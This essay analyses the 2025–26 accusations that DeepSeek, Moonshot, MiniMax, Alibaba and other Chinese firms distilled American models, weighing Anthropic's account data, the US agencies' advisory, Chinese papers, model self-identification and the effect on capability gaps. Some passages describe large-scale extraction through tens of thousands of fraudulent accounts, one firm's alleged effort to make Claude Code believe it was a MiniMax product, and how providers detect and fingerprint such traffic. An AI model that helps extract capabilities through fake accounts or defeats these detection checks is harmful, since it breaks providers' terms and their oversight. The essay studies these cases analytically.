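DeepSeek was the first Chinese developer suspected of distilling American models. When it released R1 in January 2025, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that it had distilled OpenAI's models. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), Microsoft's security researchers saw people apparently linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in 2024. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so this evidence is not fully independent.

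In a February 2026 memo to the House Select Committee on China, OpenAI complained of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work and said DeepSeek was using American models' outputs to train R1's successor, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. In a passage that Just Security quotes, OpenAI added that DeepSeek employees had "developed code" to collect outputs automatically for distillation. If OpenAI has seen that code, it has direct evidence of what DeepSeek meant to do with the outputs, but the quoted passages don't show how OpenAI learned of it.

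Anthropic gave more detail later that month, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its answer. In June it accused operators linked to Alibaba of a larger campaign of over 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reported the June accusation, citing a letter Anthropic had sent to two senior senators.

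*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the American think tank SCSP, compiles these counts and warns that nobody has independently verified them.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the requests sought | How Anthropic identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies to political questions | Traced request data to particular researchers |
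| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agent work, coding, data analysis, vision | Matched request data to senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Agent work, software engineering, long tasks | Not reported |

SCSP gives a total of 44.8 million, although the four figures add up to 45.35 million. The difference arises because Anthropic rounded its February total down to 16 million.

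A company that sells access to a model can see the time, internet address and account behind each request, as well as each account's contact and payment details. If hundreds of accounts share payment methods and send near-identical prompts at coordinated times, one organisation probably runs them. Linking the accounts to a particular firm takes further evidence, such as an internet address the firm uses or an account holder whose details match an employee's. Anthropic says it used such evidence and had "high confidence" in each of its February attributions. In some cases, other companies had seen the same customers behaving the same way.

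This method can show that a firm's employees sent the requests, though outsiders cannot check Anthropic's conclusions because it has not published the underlying records. The method is less good at showing why they sent them. The accounts linked to Alibaba averaged about 1,150 exchanges each over 45 days, or roughly 26 a day, which a busy programmer could easily reach. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) also notes that heavy business use can look like distillation by volume alone. Anthropic's case therefore depends on the pattern across accounts. It describes hundreds of coordinated accounts sending tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

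Some of the traffic may still have been ordinary work. American security agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write its own software. An engineer in Shanghai who fixes a program with Claude Code breaks Anthropic's ban on access from China, but this is distillation only if the company trains a model on the results. Anthropic does not say how much of the traffic was ordinary work and how much was distillation.

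The requests linked to DeepSeek are few but more revealing. They were instructions for Claude to grade answers against a marking scheme, which is useful for reinforcement learning, and to write replies about dissidents and party leaders that would satisfy Chinese censors. Few customers other than a developer training a Chinese chatbot would want both.

Anthropic comes closest to linking collection with training in the MiniMax case. It says it detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and that the timing matched MiniMax's public plans. That match is good circumstantial evidence of a link. Anthropic also says that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, but this proves little because ordinary customers also switch to new models quickly.

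Anthropic has an interest in making these claims. It competes with all four companies and supports export controls on chips, and it argued in its February report that distillation makes the controls more necessary. It sent the June letter shortly before a Senate hearing on AI. But the accusations also embarrass Anthropic, since it had to admit that almost 49,000 fraudulent accounts got past its checks.

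### The White House memo and the security agencies' advisory

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent the heads of federal agencies a memo accusing groups based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. Kratsios wrote, in a sentence quoted by PC Gamer, that the government "has information indicating" this, without specifying the information. ASIS reported that he put the number of proxy accounts in the tens of thousands, which could simply be Anthropic's figure from two months earlier.

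TechRadar reported that a State Department cable also asked American diplomats to raise the issue with foreign governments. The cable mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies Anthropic had accused in February. In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*.

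The most detailed official accusation is a joint cybersecurity advisory that the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued on 8 September 2026. The agencies say that Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024.

Some of the claims are specific. The agencies say that Moonshot used data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They also accuse Z.ai of distilling billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). An American AI company could not establish such links from its own customer records, which don't show what happens to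 an answer after it leaves the company's servers. Intelligence agencies might know more but be unable to reveal how. However, the entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot only list models and skills, and include no logs, prompts or internal documents.

The lists also contain mistakes. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve came out after that, including Grok 4 in July, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 during 2025, so the agencies may mean later versions, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were still released after the period the agencies give.

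The list for Moonshot has problems too. It counts Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and its nickname, Nano Banana, as two models. It also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a permissive licence, so training on its outputs may be authorised. These problems make the lists poor evidence about any particular model, but they don't show that the accusation is false.

Two of the agencies' broader claims are inferences. The first is that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' work, which the agencies conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale alone cannot support that conclusion, because a company could collect billions of tokens and still depend mainly on other data and its own research. The second is that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld notes that the agencies offer no direct evidence of state direction,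 and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that awareness is a much weaker charge than direction.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading, because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. The figure covers only V3's final training run, and the agencies give no estimate of their own.

Some of this evidence overlaps with Anthropic's. For example, the agencies repeat the claim that MiniMax redirected its traffic within 24 hours. But they date Alibaba's distillation to late 2025, months before the campaign in Anthropic's letter, and they cover models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. They evidently had other sources, which may have included those companies.

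The government also gains from the accusations, which help to justify its limits on chip exports. Both the memo and the advisory came within weeks of a meeting between Trump and Xi, and Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation* suggests that planned talks on AI security explain the September timing. But officials also have reasons to hold back. Freifeld reported in June that the Commerce Department had delayed putting DeepSeek on a trade blacklist to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

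### What Chinese researchers have published

The best evidence that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models comes from their own papers. In November 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The resulting article, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), describes researchers using American models to answer questions, write code and solve difficult problems, and companies building software to automate the process.

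One of the clearest examples is a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini. This produced 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation attracts teams short of computing power because they can reuse the answer to an expensive query without running it again. The researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

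The student in this project was an Alibaba model, but that does not implicate Alibaba, because anyone can download Qwen and train it. In a more relevant paper from April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, refining and scoring the answers, and training smaller Qwen models on them. This is an accused company's own account of training Qwen models on OpenAI's outputs, but it doesn't show that Alibaba used the material in the Qwen models it released.

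Reuters also found a February 2026 paper by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan. They used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, and trained a smaller model to produce such plans.

These papers are in some ways more convincing than the accusations, because the researchers had no reason to invent evidence against themselves and explained their work in enough detail for others to check. But a company that was secretly collecting Claude's answers through false accounts would be unlikely to publish a paper about it. The papers therefore confirm that the practice exists in China, but not the campaigns that Anthropic and the agencies describe. It is also unclear how many of the projects broke OpenAI's terms, which allow some exceptions.

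Reuters found no Chinese government document telling companies to distil American models, but official documents do encourage distillation in general. In January 2026, for example, eight government agencies published a policy on AI in manufacturing that supports distillation as a way to spread AI through industry.

Reuters earlier reviewed more than 80 papers and patents and found that researchers linked to China's military had trained specialised models on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026). Some of that evidence came from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank.

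### Traces in the models themselves

A model's output can also reveal something about its training. When DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, users found that it often introduced itself as ChatGPT, and users have since reported other Chinese chatbots calling themselves Claude. A language model has no independent knowledge of its own name and produces whatever name its training makes most likely. A model trained on thousands of conversations in which an assistant says "I am Claude" may therefore say the same.

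Such conversations can enter a model's training data through distillation or through ordinary web text. People have posted enough of ChatGPT's answers online since 2022 for Gudibande and colleagues to build most of their training data from them. In December 2023 Google's Gemini, when asked in Chinese, told some users that it was Ernie, a chatbot made by the Chinese search company Baidu. Stray web text is a more likely explanation than Google secretly distilling Ernie.

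A model that gives its own name correctly may still have been distilled from another. A developer can delete other models' names from the data before training, or train the model to give the right name afterwards. The American agencies say that MiniMax tried to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. If that worked, the resulting text might not mention Claude.

Lee and colleagues tried to make such tests more systematic in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025). They pressed models to contradict their stated identity, and separately compared their answers with GPT-4o's. Most of the well-known models they tested showed strong signs of distillation, with the exceptions of Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao. The comparison has the same weakness as the evidence from names, because two models can also write alike if they learned from the same web pages or if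 their developers prefer the same style. It also cannot show whether a developer generated the training text with OpenAI's models or found it online.

A planted signal would be much better evidence. An American company could give suspected accounts answers with an unusual statistical pattern in their wording, then check whether a Chinese model later showed the same pattern. If it did, and nobody had published those answers, training on web text could not explain the match. Anthropic's February report contains no such result.

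### DeepSeek's reply

DeepSeek says that V3, the base model for R1, may have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly, through web text. In the peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, the company said that V3 had learned from ordinary web pages and e-books, without deliberately added synthetic data. It acknowledged that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying examples of reasoning from OpenAI's models.

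This denial is specific, and DeepSeek made it in a place where a false statement would damage the company's reputation. But reviewers can check a paper's methods and results far more easily than trillions of tokens of training data. DeepSeek also made the statement five months before Anthropic's accusation, so it does not address the 150,000 exchanges with Claude. It does not flatly contradict OpenAI's memo either, because DeepSeek's employees could have collected OpenAI's outputs for experiments or for later models without using them in V3 or R1.

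The other companies have said little. None of the six responded to requests for comment on the September advisory, according to The Next Web. Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about Anthropic's letter, and did not respond to questions about its researchers' paper.

### The Chinese government's reply

China's embassy in Washington called the White House's April accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Liu Chang, an embassy spokesman, called the September advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. On 9 September, the Ministry of Commerce gave the fullest response. CCTV News published it in Chinese in *商务部回应美方所谓AI蒸馏指控* (2026) ("Commerce ministry responds to the US's so-called AI distillation accusations"), and Xinhua published an English version in *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

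The ministry said that the accusations had no basis in fact or law, and made these arguments:

- Distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and it helps poorer countries benefit from AI.
- American companies distil Chinese models heavily, as their own technical reports disclose, while China keeps its open models available to them.
- Some American companies abuse their dominant position by putting broad regional bans in their terms of use, and the advisory lends those terms official support.
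- By issuing the accusation through security agencies, Washington is using state power to protect a few companies' interests and an American monopoly on computing power.

The ministry offered to discuss the issue in talks between the two governments, but promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. It mostly defended distillation as a normal practice. It said the charges had no factual basis, but did not specifically deny that the six companies trained on American outputs, and did not mention the fraudulent accounts. When US Commerce Department officials raised the issue privately in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials also defended distillation as standard and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitment, according to an American official who spoke to Reuters.

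Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, complain that the American agencies "provided no evidence". That is fair about the lists for DeepSeek and Moonshot, which come without supporting records, but less fair to the American case as a whole, because Alibaba's own paper describes training on OpenAI's outputs. Beijing also has its own interests in the dispute, since sanctions would hurt Chinese companies and a ban on distillation would deprive them of a cheap source of training data.

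### Do the Americans have a double standard?

The ministry is right that Americans train on Chinese models, as OpenThoughts did with R1. But R1's licence allows this, while Anthropic's terms forbid the equivalent use of Claude. SCSP argues that authorisation is the key difference. The ministry's complaint about regional bans partly answers this by questioning whether the American terms are fair, but it doesn't show that Chinese companies obeyed them.

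A stronger version of the hypocrisy charge is that OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals trained their own models on huge amounts of internet text, much of it used without asking the people who wrote it. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that artists, authors and media organisations are now suing AI companies over this. Even Just Security, which wants sanctions on the Chinese companies, accepts that it has to answer the charge.

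The comparison weakens the moral case against the Chinese companies more than the legal one. A company that copied novels without permission has weak grounds to complain when a rival copies its chatbot's answers. But a court could find both that American companies were allowed to train on public text and that Chinese companies broke a contract by opening accounts under false names. Neither finding would show whether the answers were used to train R1, Qwen or Kimi K3.

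## How much of China's progress depends on distillation?

Chinese developers collect answers from American models, but that doesn't show how much worse their own models would be without those answers. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) explain why this matters for policy by asking how large the US lead would be if American companies slowed down to make AI safer. Any progress that Chinese developers owe to American models would then slow too, while progress from their own chips, staff and data would continue.

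### The strong claim and the weaker one

In an AsiaOne article, a US official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed in the same article, calling distillation one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic took a position closer to the official's in July, when it said that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation and asked for tighter export controls (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

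Nathan Lambert, the best-known sceptic, wrote in Interconnects that distillation contributed to Kimi K3 "at most to a relatively small degree". He has a stake in the argument, since he has built open models partly by distilling other models and fears that a crackdown would hurt American researchers who do the same. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed to K3 but doesn't come close to fully explaining it.

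Lambert and Mowshowitz disagree more sharply about the teacher model. Mowshowitz suspects that much of K3's distilled data came from Claude Fable 5. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, argues that Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on K3 or GLM-5.2. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, mentions only one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model. This fits Lambert's account better, although that one case could be large.

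The timing also casts doubt on the official's claim. SCSP estimates from Epoch AI's chart that the gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, before widening again. American agencies date the distillation campaigns from "at least late 2024", so most of the narrowing came before the period they describe. Chinese developers may have trained on ChatGPT's answers earlier without anyone recording it, and the official may have meant the gains of 2026. SCSP warns that "convergence does not establish causation".

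### How much text did each company collect?

The number of exchanges Anthropic attributes to each company gives a rough idea of how much training text that company could have obtained. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Epoch AI multiplied the lower figure by a round 10 million exchanges to estimate that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens. With Anthropic's count of 13 million exchanges, the estimate would be 130 billion.

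Anthropic published much larger counts in September. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). It also linked more than 23 million to Moonshot, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. The table adds a lower rate of 1,000 tokens, closer to an ordinary chat:

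| Company, month of Anthropic's report | Exchanges | Tokens at 1,000 each | Tokens at 10,000 each | Tokens at 25,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February | 150,000 | 0.15 billion | 1.5 billion | 3.75 billion |
| Moonshot, February | 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 34 billion | 85 billion |
| MiniMax, February | 13 million | 13 billion | 130 billion | 325 billion |
| Moonshot, September | 23 million | 23 billion | 230 billion | 575 billion |
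| Alibaba, September | 151 million | 151 billion | 1,510 billion | 3,775 billion |

For comparison, DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distill R1 into smaller models. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* puts the OpenThoughts dataset at about 10 billion tokens, and Lambert says the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an American open model he worked on, totaled 20 billion tokens.

DeepSeek's total is below 4 billion even at the highest rate. Lambert expected the Claude data to have a negligible effect on V4 and guessed that a small team had collected it without most of the company knowing. But DeepSeek may have relied on distilling other models. Epoch AI mentions an analysis of the words and phrases that models tend to use, which suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give such evidence.

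Even at 1,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax could have obtained more text than the OpenThoughts dataset contains. Lambert accepts that 150 to 400 billion tokens, his estimate for MiniMax and Moonshot together in February, could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. Moonshot's September total also exceeds 20 billion tokens at every rate of tokens per exchange. Alibaba's total is so large that ordinary fine-tuning could hardly use it all, so many of its exchanges were probably short, repetitive or unrelated to training.

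These results depend heavily on what counts as an exchange. When Claude works as an agent, each step may be a separate exchange in which it rereads the whole task so far. If an average task took 40 steps, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would amount to 325,000 complete examples, and most of the 130 billion tokens would be repetition. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent live customer conversations through Claude and trained on the responses. A company cannot choose its customers' questions, so these conversations may teach a model less than selected problems would. On the other hand, Anthropic can count only the traffic it detected, and its figures leave out distillation from other American models.

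The companies that collected the most did not have the best models. DeepSeek, with by far the smallest count, had the strongest Chinese model that CAISI had tested by May. In Lambert's July ranking of companies by their best model, Moonshot was third in the world, Z.ai fifth and Alibaba eighth. This is weak evidence against the strong claim, because companies also differ in compute and skill, and Alibaba may not have released a model trained on its latest data by July.

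### Do Chinese models develop as the strong claim implies?

K3 beat some of its possible teachers on individual tests, although people sometimes argue that a student model cannot overtake its teacher and that a country relying on distillation will therefore always be behind. According to scaling01, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But Moonshot chose those tests, and K3's preliminary ECI score was below that of the older Opus 4.7.

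A model that clearly outperforms its supposed teacher may still have been distilled from it. Lambert points out that Claude Sonnet was once Anthropic's best model, ahead of the larger Opus, and says this was largely because Sonnet had learned from versions of Opus. China's failure to lead the ECI also doesn't prove that it depends on distillation, since companies with a tenth of the compute would probably trail anyway.

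If Chinese progress depends on distillation, Chinese scores should rise some months after each major American release, because a Chinese company can distil an American model only once it has access to it. mtslive argues in *Moonshot's Red Queen* that, at least before K3, obvious distillation made it reasonable to expect open models to trail public American releases by six months. K3's preliminary ECI score fits a delay of five or six months, but its place on Artificial Analysis's index does not.

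The record for 2025 is also mixed. The best Chinese ECI score stayed flat from GPT-5's release in August through the end of the year. V4 Pro matched GPT-5 about eight months after that release, which was enough time either to distil the model or to reproduce its methods independently.

Competitors can catch up quickly without access to a rival's outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outline of its design came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months, scoring 80% where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Epoch AI has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of the announcement of o1. Even a developer that already knows what to do may need three months for a new training run. Either distillation or ordinary imitation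 would therefore probably produce a delay of several months after an American release.

K3's weakness at hacking seems to support the strong claim. K3 programmed well but never reached the final stage of the joint British and American exploit test. American companies restrict their models' answers about hacking, so a model that learned to program from Claude's answers would have seen few examples of attacks.

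But GLM-5.2 was closer to the leaders in hacking, the restricted subject, than it was overall. CAISI matched it to a four-month-old American model in hacking and a six-month-old one overall. The exploit test also requires many correct steps in a row, and Chinese models often struggle with long tasks even when the subject is harmless. Biology is another counterexample. According to Mowshowitz, K3 beat Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's GeneBench-Pro, a test of judgement in computational biology, even though Fable 5 refused most of the requests in it.

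Lambert and Brand argue in *Open models recap* that if distillation were enough, anyone could match GLM-5.2 or K3 by training on their outputs. Asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Elon Musk answered "Partly", according to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. Yet xAI's Grok 4.5 ranked below K3 in Lambert's July list, despite xAI's greater resources. The comparison is not entirely fair, because American companies are easier to sue and so may distil less than Chinese ones.

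### What Chinese developers do for themselves

A company can buy or extract example answers, but reinforcement learning requires training a model on its own attempts. Lambert argues that distillation matters most early in post-training, when it gives a model some initial skill in an unfamiliar subject. He cites CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead. A Chinese developer could collect good answers to similar problems, fine-tune on them and then begin a long process of data filtering and reinforcement learning. He thinks the early stage contributes a smaller share of the final result than it used to.

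Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery believes that distillation is becoming more important because Chinese companies use the best American models to grade their own models' attempts. Lambert replies that this would be too slow and expensive, since a large reinforcement learning run involves tens of millions of attempts, and might not work better than a specialised grader. Anthropic's September figures weaken his objection about speed and expense. Alibaba's traffic reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day, enough to grade 30 million attempts in about ten days, although nobody has shown that Alibaba used it for grading.

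Chinese developers have published enough about their methods to show that they do much of this work themselves. According to Lambert's summary of their training, Kimi K2.5 went from fine-tuning on text to reinforcement learning across coding, images, reasoning and agent work, and GLM-5 had separate rounds of reinforcement learning for reasoning, agent tasks and general use. These accounts describe capable engineering, but they do not show how much of the fine-tuning text came from American models.

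K3's size is stronger evidence. Anyone who downloads its weights can confirm that it has 2.8 trillion parameters, and a developer cannot get a base model of that size by collecting chatbot answers. Even 230 billion tokens from Claude would be small beside the trillions used in general training. Moonshot also says in its launch material that changes to K3's design, training and data made it about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2. But the parameter count exaggerates the work involved, because K3 uses only 16 of its 896 experts (specialised components) for each token.

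Progress without distillation can still depend on the United States. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* ("GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 will probably come later"; Cornelißen, 2026) cites The Information, an American technology publication, as saying that Nvidia chips in foreign data centres were decisive in developing K3. Lambert and Brand believe that Chinese companies' access to such chips grew substantially in the six to nine months before K3. They also mention that Chinese companies have begun buying more training data, and that having fewer customers to serve leaves them more chips for training.

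### The natural experiment of late 2026

If Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation, they should fall further behind when they lose access to American models. Reports in November 2026 suggested that this was beginning to happen. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Z.ai had missed its target of releasing GLM-5.5 that month, partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Constantin reports a similar account from Moonshot, where safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed work and the company had started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead.

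Several other things changed at about the same time:

- The US rule restricting Chinese access to chips in foreign data centres took effect on 19 November.
- American companies released four new models in early September, and Anthropic followed with Claude Fable 5.2 in November.
- Artificial Analysis made its index harder in September and again in October.
- Z.ai was attempting a model of about 3 trillion parameters, four times as large as the one behind GLM-5.4.

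The harder tests and Fable 5.2 explain most of the wider gap on Artificial Analysis's index, so the gap is poor evidence about distillation. The effects of lost access might show up in the next Chinese models, but so would the effects of the chip rule, and the two would be hard to separate.

Z.ai's delay is better evidence, because the company was already having trouble before the chip rule took effect. But a fourfold increase in size could delay any model, and the source blamed the safeguards only in part. The same source feared that the chip rule would have a larger effect, pushing GLM-5.5 from the end of the year to the first quarter of 2027 or later. People familiar with Moonshot said that losing all foreign compute could lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more. Moonshot also cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia,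 according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

The News International also gives the only direct estimate of how much distillation helps. In October, DeepSeek's researchers reportedly calculated that their lag would grow from three to six months to nine if they lost access completely. If so, distillation cuts DeepSeek's lag by three to six months, or by one-third to two-thirds. The US official's claim would be roughly right for DeepSeek at the upper end of that range, but at the lower end distillation would be an important help and not the main reason the company keeps up.

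The estimate is second-hand, and nobody outside DeepSeek knows how the researchers made it. It is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's small number of exchanges with Claude, unless the company relies more on other American models. But it agrees with the rough calculation from compute, which left about four months to be explained by distillation and all other advantages combined. That calculation assumed a rate of progress, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

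### Would cutting off access work?

American companies can make distillation slower and more expensive, but probably cannot stop it. Thompson, quoted in Willison (2026), *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, calls stopping it "nearly impossible" because collecting answers only requires using the service. Lambert thinks limiting chip sales would have far more effect. Moonshot's move to Google's and Meta's models shows why a few companies acting alone may achieve little. Developers can also keep using the older Claude answers they have saved, especially since the newest model is often not the best teacher.

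Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete cut-off would cause a temporary setback and hurt independent Chinese developers most. Large technology companies have other sources of data, such as ByteDance's videos and Xiaomi's records of how people use its devices. Alibaba is hard to explain on this view, because it is a large technology company, yet Anthropic attributes more exchanges to it than to any independent developer.

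Kevin Xu, an investor who writes Interconnected, also suggests that allowing some distillation could help the United States in the long run, because developers who rely on copying may never learn the techniques they need to take the lead. Cutting them off would force them to. Z.ai has already switched on part of a data centre that uses Chinese chips, and it says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three or four times its size. But companies can learn new techniques while they distil, as Moonshot's published work shows, so it is unclear how much harder they would try if they were cut off.

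### What would settle the question

The most useful experiment would be to train the same model twice, once on answers from an American model and once on answers from an open Chinese model, then compare the two versions on private tests. Only a developer with a large base model could do this at full scale. Brand doubts that a Chinese company would publish the results, because it would have to reveal how it got the American answers.

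American companies could provide evidence without help from China, because they know when they blocked each group of accounts and which skills the users were trying to extract. If Anthropic blocked one Chinese company in June and another in September, researchers could check whether the first fell behind earlier, and whether it did so mainly in the skills it had been extracting. The researchers would also need to know how much compute each company had and whether it had found another model to distill.

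If Chinese developers match a model that an American company keeps private before any comparable American model is available to the public, distillation cannot explain all of their progress. K3 had not done this by July, when it was still behind Mythos Preview.

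## Does open-source work move advances between the two countries?

A Chinese developer has less reason to extract answers from Claude if what it needs has already been published. Papers explain methods, open-source software saves engineers from implementing them, and open weights provide a finished model, which costs far more to make than a paper or software. In 2023 most of this help went from the United States to China. By 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese, and American companies were building products on them.

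### What Chinese developers took from American work

*Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper by Google researchers, introduced the Transformer, which developers in both countries use. According to Luong, the leading American companies now guard their training methods and data as trade secrets, so rivals learn less from their papers than they once did.

Universities still publish their research, and it reaches both countries at about the same time. In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert traces the spread of Gated DeltaNet, a way for a model to keep track of a long text with less computation. Researchers at MIT and Nvidia introduced it in late 2024. Moonshot developed a related design for Kimi K3, Alibaba switched to one for Qwen, and Lambert's former team used the original for an American open model, Olmo Hybrid. The idea took about a year and a half to go from a paper to leading models. Because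 developers in both countries used it, it probably did little to change the gap.

Open software is harder to replace than any one paper. Most AI researchers, including those in China, write their models in PyTorch, a free library that began at Meta. It handles training calculations and spreads them across many chips. Luong notes that Baidu has built an alternative called PaddlePaddle, and Huawei one called MindSpore, as part of a long effort to depend less on foreign technology. The US government could not easily withdraw PyTorch, since anyone may copy and modify the code. But most new tools are released for PyTorch and Nvidia chips first, which gives Chinese developers another reason to want Nvidia's chips.

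Meta also supplied the best-known open weights. It released its first Llama model to researchers in February 2023 and allowed most companies to use Llama 2 commercially that July. In November the Beijing startup 01.AI released Yi-34B, which briefly ranked among the best open models. A developer then pointed out that Yi had Llama's architecture with two components renamed. 01.AI restored Llama's names and now states in Yi's documentation that the model shares Llama's architecture but that the company trained the weights from scratch.

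Copying a model's design saves less work than reusing its weights. By copying Llama's design, 01.AI avoided experiments with the model's structure and could use software that others had written for Llama, but it still had to collect the data and pay for the training. DeepSeek started in much the same way. Its first paper on language models, in January 2024, described a design that "largely follows" Llama's.

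Chinese developers now depend little on American weights. A year after that paper, DeepSeek still used Llama for two of the six small models it distilled from R1, and Qwen for the other four, according to Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 shockwave* (2026). (Luong's table of Chinese models mistakenly lists R1 itself, rather than these smaller versions, as built on Qwen and Llama.) By July 2026 the strongest American open model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, scored 38 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 57 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, so a Chinese company looking for a model to adapt can find a better one at home.

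Meta has also moved away from open models. It never released Behemoth, the most powerful version of Llama 4, and its next models were closed. Luong attributes the change partly to concern that Chinese developers, DeepSeek in particular, had used Llama to speed up their own work. If that was the aim, the change came too late to have much effect, because Chinese developers no longer needed Llama.

### Two methods from DeepSeek

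In May 2024 DeepSeek published multi-head latent attention, a way to reduce the memory a model needs for long texts. A Transformer uses all the earlier tokens to generate each new one. For each earlier token it stores a key, which it uses to compute how relevant the token is, and a value, which holds the information the token contributes. Many "attention heads" do this in parallel in every layer, normally with their own keys and values, so the stored data grows quickly as the text gets longer.

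DeepSeek's V3 has 61 layers of 128 heads, and each key or value is a list of 128 numbers. Storing them all would take 128 × 128 × 2 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. At two bytes per number, a text of 100,000 tokens would fill about 400 gigabytes, five times the memory of an H100 chip. DeepSeek instead compresses the model's internal description of a token, h, into a shorter list, c, from which it can recover the keys and values:

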